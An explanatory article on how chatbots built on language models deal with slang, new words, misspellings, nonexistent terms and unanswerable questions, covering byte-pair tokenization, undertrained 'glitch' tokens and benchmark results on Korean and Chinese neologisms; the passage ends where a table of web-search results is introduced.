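# How chatbots handle unfamiliar words and questions they cannot answer

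## What an unfamiliar input is and how a chatbot can respond

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with people in everyday language. Companies use chatbots to deal with customers, and many people use general ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, to look things up or draft text. In a modern chatbot, the replies come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People often write to it in language that was rare in that text, such as slang, dialect, typing errors and words that came into use last month. They also ask, in plain words, about things the model has no information on. The chatbot can therefore reply badly either because it does not understand the words or because it understands them but has no answer.

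Suppose a customer writes to an electronics shop's chatbot, "these headphones are cooked, can you run it back". She means that the headphones are broken and she wants a replacement.

Dictionaries explain only part of the customer's message. Merriam-Webster's entry for *cooked* includes the informal sense "no longer functioning", with the example "My phone is cooked". "Run it back" is harder to interpret. Green's Dictionary of Slang defines it as playing a rematch, and the senses of "run back" that OneLook takes from Wiktionary include doing something over. Idioms.Online's *Run Back* gives a different meaning, to return an item quickly to a place or person. None of these sources lists "send me another pair". The customer has extended "do it again" to mean that, and a human shop assistant would probably understand her. A literal reader may think the first half of the message is about heat and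 the second is about a return, and start a refund for headphones that got too hot.

### How a language model is trained

In training, a language model guesses what comes next in a stretch of text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. Given only "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training program compares these with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make "had" more probable next time. Then the model gets "Mary had" and guesses again. Large models train on trillions of words. The model actually predicts tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.

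Training produces a very large set of numbers, with no word list that anyone could use to check whether a word is known. A word that occurred three times in the training text has hardly changed those numbers compared with one that occurred a million times. The model can compute probabilities for the next token whatever the user types, so it can still produce a reply. The reply also depends partly on chance. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which "right", "around" and "back" all complete sensibly, and explains that the same question may therefore get different answers. The customer could send her message twice and get an offer of new headphones the first time and a refund form the second.

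A model at this stage continues text rather than answering it. CSET notes that a request opening with "Please write a Python function" would probably produce nothing useful. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes doing this with a specific dataset or with a scheme that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often according to what people prefer. Fine-tuning shapes how a chatbot replies, including whether it guesses at an unfamiliar word or asks about it.

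A shop that runs a customer service chatbot may not have trained the model itself. It can use another company's model and add its own instructions and documents. Many such systems use retrieval, which means they look up documents or web pages and give them to the model with the user's question. When a reply is wrong, the fault may be in the model or in what the shop built around it.

A model's training data also has a training cutoff, the date after which no text was added, and most people use the model long after that date. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the text for Claude Opus 4.5 ran to August 2025. Anthropic released that model in November 2025 and plans to keep it in service until at least November 2026, when its newest text will be fifteen months old. The company also gives an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025. Such gaps probably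 arise because people have not yet written much about the most recent months when developers gather the text. The two dates can also be the same, as in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* specifications, which put both in May 2026 for a model released that July.

So a model's knowledge decreases gradually near its cutoff, as tests on new vocabulary show. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested models on Korean neologisms, which are words, or new senses of old words, that have recently come into use. The five models it followed year by year could define only 13 to 30% of the words that had appeared in their own cutoff year. Some of those words will have appeared too late to be in the training data, and others were probably in it but only rarely.

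### From fixed intents to a reply for everything

Developers used to build chatbots to handle only a set range of "user intents", each tied to a particular action, as Bender (2024) recalls in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. An intent is a fixed purpose, such as "track my order", to which the system assigns a message. Bender, a linguist, credits this design with making fairly clear to users what the system can do, but says it takes a lot of time to extend and breaks easily. If a message fits none of the intents, it is out of scope, and the system sends a prewritten fallback reply or hands the conversation over to a human employee. The headphones message might well be handled this way. But a system with a fixed list of intents can still pick the wrong one, and it might assign the message to "returns" because of the word "back".

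A language model can reply to any input, and the reply will usually be fluent and on topic. Bender thinks this fluency misleads people, because the model learns only which sequences of letters and punctuation are likely, and readers supply the meaning. CSET reports that experts disagree fiercely about whether such a program "understands" anything, but disagree little about whether it forms useful statistical representations of language. For the purposes of a customer with broken headphones, the chatbot has understood her if its reply fits what she meant, whichever side is right.

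### What "out-of-distribution" means for text

Researchers call an input unlike those a model was trained on "out-of-distribution". *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the simple example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe. The line is much harder to draw for a general chatbot, because its training text already includes recipes, tweets, court rulings and many misspellings. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, then adding typos to the test stories. Anything misspelt was therefore almost certainly new to the model. Outsiders cannot be this sure that an input is new to a commercial chatbot.

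Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found little consensus on how to define out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, text and distinguished two kinds. In a background shift, the style or subject changes but the task stays the same, as when a system trained on news receives tweets. In a semantic shift, the message calls for a category the system has never had. In their example, a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

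The two shifts are best detected with different signals. Arora and colleagues compared two: how improbable a language model rates the text, and how low a classifier's confidence is in its own answer. They scored each signal on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect detection. When a system trained on film reviews was given reviews of local businesses, improbability scored 98.7 and low confidence 57.5. When a system was given news stories from categories missing in its training, low confidence did better, scoring 78.9 to improbability's 60.2.

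In the same experiments, the classifier trained on film reviews judged 93.8% of them correctly as positive or negative, and it managed 94.4% on the business reviews, even though the text was plainly different. Other changes reduced accuracy much more. A classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentences came from a different collection. These systems were tiny by current standards, so the percentages do not carry over to today's chatbots, but it is still true that strange input and misunderstood input overlap only partly. For a chatbot, "out-of-distribution" chiefly concerns words and phrasings that were rare in the training data or absent from it.

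### Five kinds of unfamiliar wording

The clearest case of an unfamiliar input is a word coined after a model's training cutoff, so the same word can be unfamiliar to one model and familiar to another. "Long covid" was new to any model whose training text ended in 2019, but it is ordinary vocabulary for a model with text from 2025. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) includes it in a collection of 2,505 recent English neologisms. Some of these can be partly understood from their parts. Anyone who knows "doom" and "scrolling" can make a fair guess at "doomscrolling", the habit of reading bad news online for far too long.

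Other words are old but rare in the training text. A customer in Glasgow may write that her headphone socket is "shoogly", which is Scots for wobbly. People have used the word for generations, but more in speech than in print, so the training text has fewer examples of it than its age would suggest.

An old word in a new sense is more likely to mislead a model, because the model has plenty of evidence about the word, nearly all of it for the wrong meaning. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "ice", a term for petrol and diesel cars that occupy charging spaces meant for electric ones. They found that models tend to define and translate such words literally. New senses are also hard to date, so Kim and colleagues left them out of their Korean collection.

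"Cooked" looks like a word of this kind, but its age makes that doubtful. Merriam-Webster traces the group of senses that includes "no longer functioning" to 1793, and its slang page quotes an 1848 London newspaper in which a speaker recovering from an illness "thought I was cooked once". The way people use the word has changed recently, as in "chat, are we cooked?". Whether a model reads the word correctly depends less on the age of the sense than on how often that sense appeared in training and how clearly the neighbouring words point to it. Here, "headphones" helps because it makes the food sense unlikely.

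When a user misspells an ordinary word, the chatbot has to work out which word they meant. "Haedphones" should cause little trouble. Web text contains so many misspellings that a common one may be more familiar to a model than many correct but obscure words. The intended word is harder to recover when the misspelling is also a real word. For example, "can you relace them" could be a typo for "replace", but it is also a sensible request about shoes.

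Some unfamiliar inputs are words that do not exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For instance, they joined pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then used it to make "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only items with no match in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens. A chatbot should respond to a question about what entermolecule chemistry is by saying that it can find no such field.

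A word coined last month is hard to tell from a word that doesn't exist, because neither appears in the training text. The model mostly has to rely on the rest of the message or on retrieval. If the word is new, the chatbot should guess its meaning from context or ask the user, but if the word doesn't exist, it should doubt whether there is anything to explain.

### Ordinary words, missing answer

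A model may be unable to answer a question even when it contains no difficult words. For example, the answer to "Do you have the black pair in stock in Leeds today?" is in the shop's stock system. Retrieval from that system would help, but more slang in the training data would not. Other answers are missing because the event happened after the model's training cutoff, or because hardly anyone wrote the fact down.

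Arora and colleagues count unanswerable questions as a form of semantic shift, alongside the meal voucher example. That grouping is reasonable for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but someone repairing the chatbot needs to know whether it misunderstood the message or lacked the facts to answer it. Rewording the message can help tell these problems apart. If "my headphones are broken, please send me a new pair" gets the right reply and the slang version does not, the wording caused the failure. Zheng and colleagues used the same idea to study machine translation, replacing only the neologism in a sentence with a common word.

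A single message can contain both unfamiliar words and a question the chatbot cannot answer. Even if the chatbot interprets "cooked" and "run it back" correctly, it still needs information on whether the shop replaces broken headphones, and for how long after the sale.

### The possible responses

The headphones message could bring any of these seven responses.

| Response | What the shop's chatbot might write |
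|---|---|
| Correct inference | "I'm sorry they've stopped working. Let's see about getting you a replacement." |
| Clarifying question | "Would you like a new pair, or do you want to return these for a refund?" |
| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know what 'run it back' means here." |
| Invented answer | "Our Run It Back scheme guarantees you a new pair within 24 hours." (The shop has no such scheme.) |
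| Copied text | "Your headphones are cooked and you would like us to run it back." |
| Answer to a different question | "Headphones can get warm while charging. Here is how to return them for a refund." |
| Fallback reply | "Sorry, I didn't understand. Please choose Orders, Returns or Repairs." |

An invented answer, which researchers call a hallucination, is a fluent reply stated as fact but based on neither the model's knowledge nor the documents it was given. For example, an "angel shot" is a code that tells a bartender a customer is unsafe and needs help, but Zheng and colleagues report that a model defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. The form of the question also affects how often models accept a false premise. Jung and Gonen asked six fairly small models about made-up terms and names. The models treated these as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and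 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant, a question that assumes they exist.

Answering a different question is a separate fault. Headphones may get warm while charging, and the refund instructions may be accurate, so the reply would pass a fact check even though it doesn't answer the customer's question. Copying the customer's text is also a problem, because she cannot tell whether the system recognized what she meant. Zheng and colleagues list a similar translation error, in which the system leaves the English word untranslated in a Chinese sentence.

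Abstention is any reply that declines to answer a question as asked, whether by saying "I don't know", questioning the premise or asking what the user meant. Unlike a fallback reply, it is written by the model for the specific message and can name the phrase that caused the difficulty. When to abstain depends partly on how much trouble a mistake would cause. Asking a customer whether she wants a refund or a replacement takes her a few seconds, while sending her the wrong parcel label delays her by a week.

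The right response also depends on whether the model's confidence can be trusted. Researchers use the term "calibration" for how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A well-calibrated chatbot could answer when it is confident and ask when it is not.

Scoring also has to allow for abstention. Anthropic (2026) tested its models on facts from 41 subjects, without web access, and counted refusals to answer separately from errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, and gave more correct answers but also slightly more incorrect ones. Counting only correct answers would have missed the increase in errors.

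## How a model reads a word it has rarely or never seen

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which its developers choose before training starts, but its users can type anything. Translation programs of the mid-2010s typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and replaced any word outside it with a single symbol that meant "unknown". If neither "shoogly" nor "wonky" was in the vocabulary, "my socket is shoogly" and "my socket is wonky" became the same sentence before the program translated them.

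In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) translated English news into German and scored how well each system produced individual words, with 100 as a perfect score. On German words that never occurred in the training text, a system with the "unknown" symbol scored 0, although its vocabulary ran to hundreds of thousands of words. A system with a back-up dictionary scored 36.8, probably because many of the unseen words were names that it could copy unchanged. Sennrich and colleagues proposed breaking words into smaller units instead. Their best version scored slightly lower than the dictionary system on unseen words, at 33.6, but higher on rare words in general, at 41.8 against 36.8.

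"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" (Sennrich et al., 2016) argues that a competent translator can often work out a new word from its parts. Of 100 rare German words in the study, 56 were compounds and 21 were names.

### Byte-pair encoding

The method they adapted, byte-pair encoding, began as a way to compress files, and most language models now use it. It builds a vocabulary from a sample of text in four steps:

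1. Write every word as separate characters, followed by a mark for the end of the word.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, without pairing across words.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and record this merge.
4. Count again, and carry on until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Sennrich and colleagues' demonstration code uses a tiny text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. With a dot marking the end of each word, the vocabulary starts with ten letters and the dot. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs are just as frequent, but the code merges "e" and "s" first because it counted that pair first. Ten merges give the following list.

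| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now has 21 symbols. To split new text, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) breaks each word into characters and applies the recorded merges in order. For the invented word "newlowest", merges 1 to 3 build "est·", merges 4 and 5 build "low", and merges 6 and 7 build "new". Merge 8 does not apply, because "low" stands between "new" and "est·". The word becomes three pieces, "new", "low" and "est·", which all occur in words the tokenizer was trained on.

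This toy vocabulary has no "b", so it would still fail on "blow". Current tokenizers mostly avoid this problem by starting from bytes, the units in which computers store all text. A byte has 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any word, emoji or string of nonsense. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found an exception in StarCoder2, a family of models for programming code. Its tokenizer lacks one byte and inserts the end-of-document marker wherever that byte appears.

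The merges depend on how often letters occur together, and the pieces need not mean anything. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", with neither "north" nor "east" kept whole. The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, so a customer who types only in lowercase may send a model quite different input from one who uses capitals.

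Models cope surprisingly well with odd splits. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three small models on 20 benchmarks, with the text unchanged but split at random into valid pieces. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. The models seemed to treat the odd splits as misspellings. Before fine-tuning, they imitated the supposed errors and produced lines such as "I aam glade tio hear". After fine-tuning, they replied in normal English. A fluent reply is therefore poor evidence that the model read the customer's wording easily.

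### From pieces back to words

The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token in training. At this point "cooked" has the same vector in a recipe as in a complaint about headphones. The vectors then pass through a series of layers that each adjust them. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

In each layer, attention brings information to a token from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. At the last piece of a word, the model can therefore use all the earlier pieces, as well as earlier words. In "these headphones are cooked", for example, "headphones" can change the vector for "cooked". It cannot do so in "cooked headphones", because it comes after "cooked", although every later token can use both words.

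If the model assembles words from pieces, the result should appear in its vector for the last piece. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Tokens to Words*, mainly on Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made an equal number of nonwords by shuffling the pieces. They then used a simple program to tell the two groups apart using only the last piece's vector. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% at layer 13. With the second-to-last piece's vector, its accuracy was only 61%. This suggests that the model's vectors reflect a complete word, not merely pieces that often occur together.

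Next they took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", before feeding them to the model. If the model puts the word back together, the vector for "ts" should come to resemble the stored vector for "cats". At layer 15, the closest stored vector was that of the original word for more than 80% of words, and 93.2% of words matched at some layer.

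Words without their own token have no stored vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector from the word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the right word. The words came from Wikipedia articles, and the failure rate is probably higher for slang and dialect.

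Kaplan and colleagues also traced how the model assembles the pieces into a word. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends heavily to the earlier ones, and then this attention weakens by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks complete the assembly. When the researchers blocked the few feed-forward contributions that matched the whole word, the model recovered 18% of split words instead of 85%. Blocking the same number of contributions at random made little difference.

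Blocking also made the model's answers less accurate. Without blocking, Llama 2 correctly named the capitals of countries whose names had been cut in two 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74% with random blocking and to 41% when the researchers blocked the contributions that matched the country's name. The capitals were presumably still stored in the model, so a failure to read a word can look like missing knowledge.

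Kaplan and colleagues think the model looks the word up in an "inner lexicon" stored in its feed-forward networks. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, dispute this. They compared splits the model reassembles well, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", with splits it reassembles badly, such as "err" and "or" for "error", and copied parts of the computation from one run into the other. Attention in a single early layer carried much of the information about the first piece, and the feed-forward network combined it with the last piece. When they turned the feed-forward output up or down, the quality of the result changed smoothly. They argue that a lookup would have switched on or off abruptly.

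The two teams disagree less than it seems, because Kaplan and colleagues had already described their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word. Both teams also found the same order of events, which Busigin and Pinter saw in all twelve models they tested. The difference still matters for new words, because a stored entry can exist only for a word that occurred in training, while a network that combines pieces might produce something useful for a word that did not. Neither paper settles the question. Busigin and Pinter tested only words that have their own token, and they say that rare words and names may work differently.

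Their experiments also show that a sensible-looking split can fail. When they gave Llama 2 the word "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it predicted much the same next words as usual, including "technology". When they split the word into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

### Where the pieces help and where they mislead

A new compound such as "doomscrolling" is the easiest case, but a model can still get it wrong. Zheng and colleagues, who collected the English neologisms, show a machine translation that turned it into Chinese for "doom rolling", which accounts for both halves of the word but loses the sense of scrolling on a screen. Words that do not build on any existing word were harder still. The tokenizers split these into the most pieces, and the models predicted them least accurately.

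Some abbreviations leave out the parts that would explain them, and splitting them into smaller pieces cannot recover what is missing. *Yyds*, a Chinese internet expression, takes the initials of "yongyuan de shen", which means roughly "forever legendary". *CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes *yyds* in a collection of 4,759 Chinese neologisms, along with *886*, whose digits sound like "bye-bye" when read aloud in Mandarin. Whether a model can understand such a form depends on how often its training text used or explained it. GPT-5.1 correctly defined 74% of the abbreviations taken from English phrases but only 47% of those taken from Chinese ones.

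Zhao and colleagues also found that models could often explain an expression but not reconstruct the phrase behind it. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly described one expression as the Chinese for "okay" with its characters split into their components. When asked for the original characters in a separate task, it gave a paraphrase instead. The model may have learned the expression as a whole rather than decoding it piece by piece.

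When an old word gains a new sense, its tokens stay the same, so they give the model no sign that the meaning has changed. The Chinese word for fish farming, for example, now also means keeping several romantic prospects going at once. The vectors for its tokens are shaped mostly by text about fish, so the model's layers have to infer the new sense from the surrounding words. The same problem arises with the customer's "run it back", because "run", "it" and "back" are among the most common words in English. If there is little context, the model is likely to interpret the word or phrase in its familiar sense.

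A misspelling can change the split completely. In the toy vocabulary above, "newest" is a single token, but "newset" becomes "new", "s", "e", "t" and the end mark. Kaplan and colleagues tested Llama 2 on words with two neighbouring letters swapped, a letter deleted or a letter added. The model recovered the intended word about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of the words appeared at some layer. For correctly spelled words cut into odd pieces, the figures were over 80% and 93.2%, so wrong letters hurt recovery more than odd boundaries did. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models probably recover more misspelled words, but they still have to work out the intended word from the altered tokens.

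### Tokens that were almost never trained

A word can also be harder for a model to handle because it has its own token. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, often from a different or smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string that was common in the first collection may hardly occur in the second, so training barely adjusts its token's vector. Researchers call these undertrained tokens, or "glitch tokens" because of their effect on a model's replies.

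Merging also leaves fragments behind. In 2015, Sennrich and colleagues noticed that their method had created the symbol "safeguar" while building "safeguard", after which the fragment was no longer needed. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". Other undertrained tokens come from a single odd document. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2, including "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a Swiss German dialect, to one file of solutions to a word game.

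In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins drew attention to such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, including the one in the title. Many made GPT-3 give different replies to the same prompt, even at the setting that should remove randomness, and some reliably led it to insult one of the researchers.

Land and Bartolo found a way to automatically detect tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training. In many models, training gradually shrinks the input vector of any token that does not occur, so a vector close to zero suggests that the token was rarely or never seen. Other models use the same vectors for input and output. For these, the researchers compare each token with tokens that developers reserved but never used. If *u* is the average vector of the unused tokens and *e* is the vector of the token in question, the distance between them is 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*|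 |*u*|). A distance near 0 means that the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as the average vector of the unused tokens.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. If the model gives a token a probability below 1% in every prompt, they count it as undertrained. They checked this method on OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, and their measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Testing the whole vocabulary found 191 undertrained tokens, and testing only the suspicious 2% found 175.

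Every model they tested had some glitch tokens, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Reusing another model's tokenizer increased the number. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text, and they had 200 and 103 confirmed cases, compared with 49 and 67 in two versions of GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was trained on the same text as the model, had only 10. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which use the same tokenizer, had 1,827 glitch tokens in common.

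Land and Bartolo also asked commercial models to repeat likely glitch tokens. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many strings, such as "useRalative" and "ForCanBeConverted". They either wrote a different string and then could not distinguish it from the one the user had typed, or produced repetitive output. Claude 2.1 also failed on some strings, but the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a different tokenizer, had no trouble with those. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with its own undertrained tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

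The problem persists. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, though these are individual cases. They also tested ten models with published weights. On between 12% and 19.5% of the tokens in its vocabulary, each model failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the string, spelling it and counting its characters. Land and Bartolo tested only whether a model could repeat a token, so these figures do not show that the problem has grown since 2024. A model may repeat a token perfectly and still miscount its letters, which it never receives separately.

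One example is "fortawesome", which looks like "fort awesome" with the space missing. When asked about "fort awesome", a model correctly described a library of icons for websites. Without the space, the text became a single undertrained token, and the model described a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens by replacing them with smaller, well-trained tokens that spell the same text. Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token causes new faults. "Rastructure", for example, is a glitch token in one model, but its tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure". So they keep the merges, test different splits of each glitch token and use the one that works best. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average. In five of the models, accuracy on tasks such as answering questions about a name and copying it exactly rose from 45% to 68%.

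## How well models understand new words and slang

A model can put the pieces of a word together without understanding the word. Researchers test understanding by asking the model to define the word, sometimes with an example sentence, or by deleting the word from a sentence and asking which of several candidates fits the gap. The same model scores very differently on these tasks, so a figure for how many new words it "understands" means little unless the task is named.

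Kim and colleagues have the most detailed recent results, though only for Korean. Their test, KoAGE, came out in October 2026 and contains 4,271 neologisms, each with the year it first appeared. They ran it on 21 models with training cutoffs from 2021 to 2026.

### How the Korean test works

About 70% of the words came from reference works on Korean neologisms. To find the rest, Kim and colleagues searched news, blogs, chat messages, video comments and transcripts of speech. Their programs extracted and ranked 3.9 million candidates, including many names and typing errors. They then used language models to judge whether each of the top 2,000 had been new in Korean around the year it first appeared. A native speaker checked 200 of the automatically accepted words and agreed that 95.5% were neologisms.

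Kim and colleagues dated each word by the earliest use they found, so the words can be split at each model's training cutoff. A word from 2024 is new to GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, but not to Claude Sonnet 5, whose text runs to January 2026. Some words were probably in use before their recorded dates, so a few "new" words may have been in the training text. This seems to have little effect on the results, since proprietary models with a known cutoff defined 11.5% of all words dated after their cutoff and 10.1% of those dated at least a year after it.

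A language model from a different company compared each definition with a reference definition and marked it exact, partly right or wrong. The main results count only exact definitions. In 89% of 150 cases, a human rater agreed with this model on whether the definition was exact. The table gives averages for 13 proprietary models, which companies offer as a paid service, and eight smaller models with published weights.

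| Task | Proprietary, words from before the cutoff | Proprietary, words from after it | Published weights, before | Published weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it with one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose the word for a gap | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

Individual models' scores varied widely around these averages. When given only the word, Gemini 3 Flash did best, defining 64.9% of the words from before its cutoff and 25.8% of later ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the test, defined less than 1% of each group.

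Kim and colleagues told the models to write "don't know" if they did not know a word, but scored that reply as wrong. A proprietary model failed on new words almost nine times in ten, and the published scores do not show whether it admitted ignorance, gave a vague definition or made up a meaning. A customer would much prefer an admission of ignorance to a made-up meaning.

The models also received ten words in each request and did little or no reasoning before they answered. They might have done better with more reasoning. Four models repeated the test on the first 500 words at the setting that reduces randomness. Their overall scores moved by at most 3.6 points, but the two runs agreed on only 79 to 88% of the individual words, so a model may define a word correctly once and miss it the next time.

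### Why choosing is easier than defining

In the gap task, Kim and colleagues offered four candidates: the right word, another neologism formed in the same way, an expression they had rejected as a neologism, and a near-synonym that does not suit the sentence. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but a model can do much better by ruling out candidates that do not fit. Given "these headphones are ___, can I have a new pair?", a model could choose "cooked" over "wireless", "waterproof" and "brand new" without knowing what "cooked" means.

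GPT-3.5 Turbo could define almost none of the words, yet it filled 71.1% of the gaps correctly for words from before its cutoff and 63.1% for later words. The proprietary models together chose correctly 85.9% of the time on words they had failed to define. The gap task also contained fewer abbreviations, which are the hardest words to define, because Kim and colleagues had to drop many whose full phrase appeared in the same sentence and gave the answer away.

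The score depends heavily on the choice of wrong candidates. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a similar task with 1,785 Korean neologisms from online news. Some of the wrong candidates were built to be plausible in the sentence, and most of the models' mistakes came from choosing these. GPT-5.4 did best, with 66.2%, and the average was 47.3%. In Kim and colleagues' version, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 89.7% on words from before its cutoff. Both teams took words from the same yearly surveys of Korean newspapers, so the candidates probably account for much of the difference.

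Neither Korean test includes new senses of old words. Zhao and colleagues included 850 of them in their collection of Chinese neologisms, and GPT-5.1 could define 54.9% of these. When given four sentences containing the same word, three with the usual meaning and one with the new meaning, it picked out the new one 96.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that current models handle different senses well in context, but a model can find the odd one out from its topic without knowing what the word means there, for example when three sentences are about fish farming and one is about a person's love life.

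Counting only exact definitions makes the models look worse than they are. The judge marked a definition as partly right if it described something related but got the scope, the focus or the thing itself wrong. For the 1,225 words that Kim and colleagues used in both tasks, with an example sentence, the proprietary models' definitions were exact 50.3% of the time and at least partly right 80.6% of the time. The models chose the right word to fill the gap 90.4% of the time. If a shop's chatbot took "run it back" to mean "do something again", its definition would be only partly right, but it might still work out that the customer wants another pair.

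Defining a word shown in an example sentence is the closest of the three tasks to what a chatbot has to do, because a customer's message supplies some context but no list of possible meanings. How much the context helps depends on the message. When Kim and colleagues gave the proprietary models a single example sentence from a real text, the models could define 25.8% of the new words they had failed to define without one.

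Zhao and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding example sentences for 1,058 Chinese expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. Depending on the model, the chatbots could then define 37 to 50% of the expressions with one sentence and 53 to 67% with three. However, a language model that had seen the definitions wrote these sentences, so they probably revealed more about the meaning than ordinary messages do, such as a customer's "can you run it back".

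### Which new words are hardest

Abbreviations were the hardest type of word in Kim and colleagues' test. Korean speakers often make them by keeping one syllable from each word of a phrase, as in *gapbunssa* (a sudden awkward silence), which shortens a three-word phrase. Even for words from before their cutoffs, the proprietary models could define only 23.1% of abbreviations from the word alone, compared with 39.3% of set phrases made of whole nouns. Adding an example sentence raised these figures to 41.3% and 53.4%.

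A model can also misread an abbreviation whose syllables happen to form other words. *Naesegabul* is a shortened phrase, but it can be split into *naese*, "the next life", and *gabul*, "an advance on wages". A model that reads it this way will give a plausible definition unrelated to the real meaning.

The models had the most trouble with everyday expressions. Kim and colleagues sorted the words into institutional terms, popular culture and colloquial language. Given only the word, the proprietary models correctly defined 37% of the institutional terms, 32% of the popular culture terms and 27% of the colloquial terms from before their training cutoffs. Half of the colloquial terms are abbreviations or blends, which join parts of two words, whereas two-thirds of the institutional terms are strings of whole nouns, which give more clues to their meaning.

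The parts of a word matter even more when the model has never seen it. Among words from after their training cutoff, the proprietary models correctly defined 19.5% of those whose parts made the meaning fairly clear, but only 1.9% of those whose parts gave little clue to it. This suggests that when they defined one of these words correctly, they had mostly worked it out from its parts.

Models also have trouble with words from shortly before the cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol's training text ends in February 2026. Among the words that Kim and colleagues collected from the web, the model could define 69% of those from 2020, 57% of those from 2024, 42% of those from 2025 and 26% of those from 2026. So it probably can't define a word even if the word was a year old when training ended. Older words occurred in more of Kim and colleagues' documents, and models defined the more frequent words better. Among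 equally frequent words, models still defined older ones better, by about 3.5 percentage points per year of age, but the researchers could count occurrences only in their own documents, not in the models' training text.

The range of 13 to 30% for words from the cutoff year comes from only five models and does not hold for all the models Kim and colleagues tested, though they stress how regular it is among models of different overall ability. Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, defined 1.1% of the words from its cutoff year, and GPT-3.5 Turbo defined 0.5%.

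Models also don't always do better with new words from their own country. The Korean model Solar Pro 4 defined 30% of the Korean words from before its cutoff, less than half of Gemini 3 Flash's share. But Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, defined 67.7% of the Chinese expressions in Zhao and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. Most of the 18 models in that test defined fewer than 40%.

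### Looking a word up

Kim and colleagues also let three models search the web for words from after their cutoffs. The table shows how many they defined exactly.

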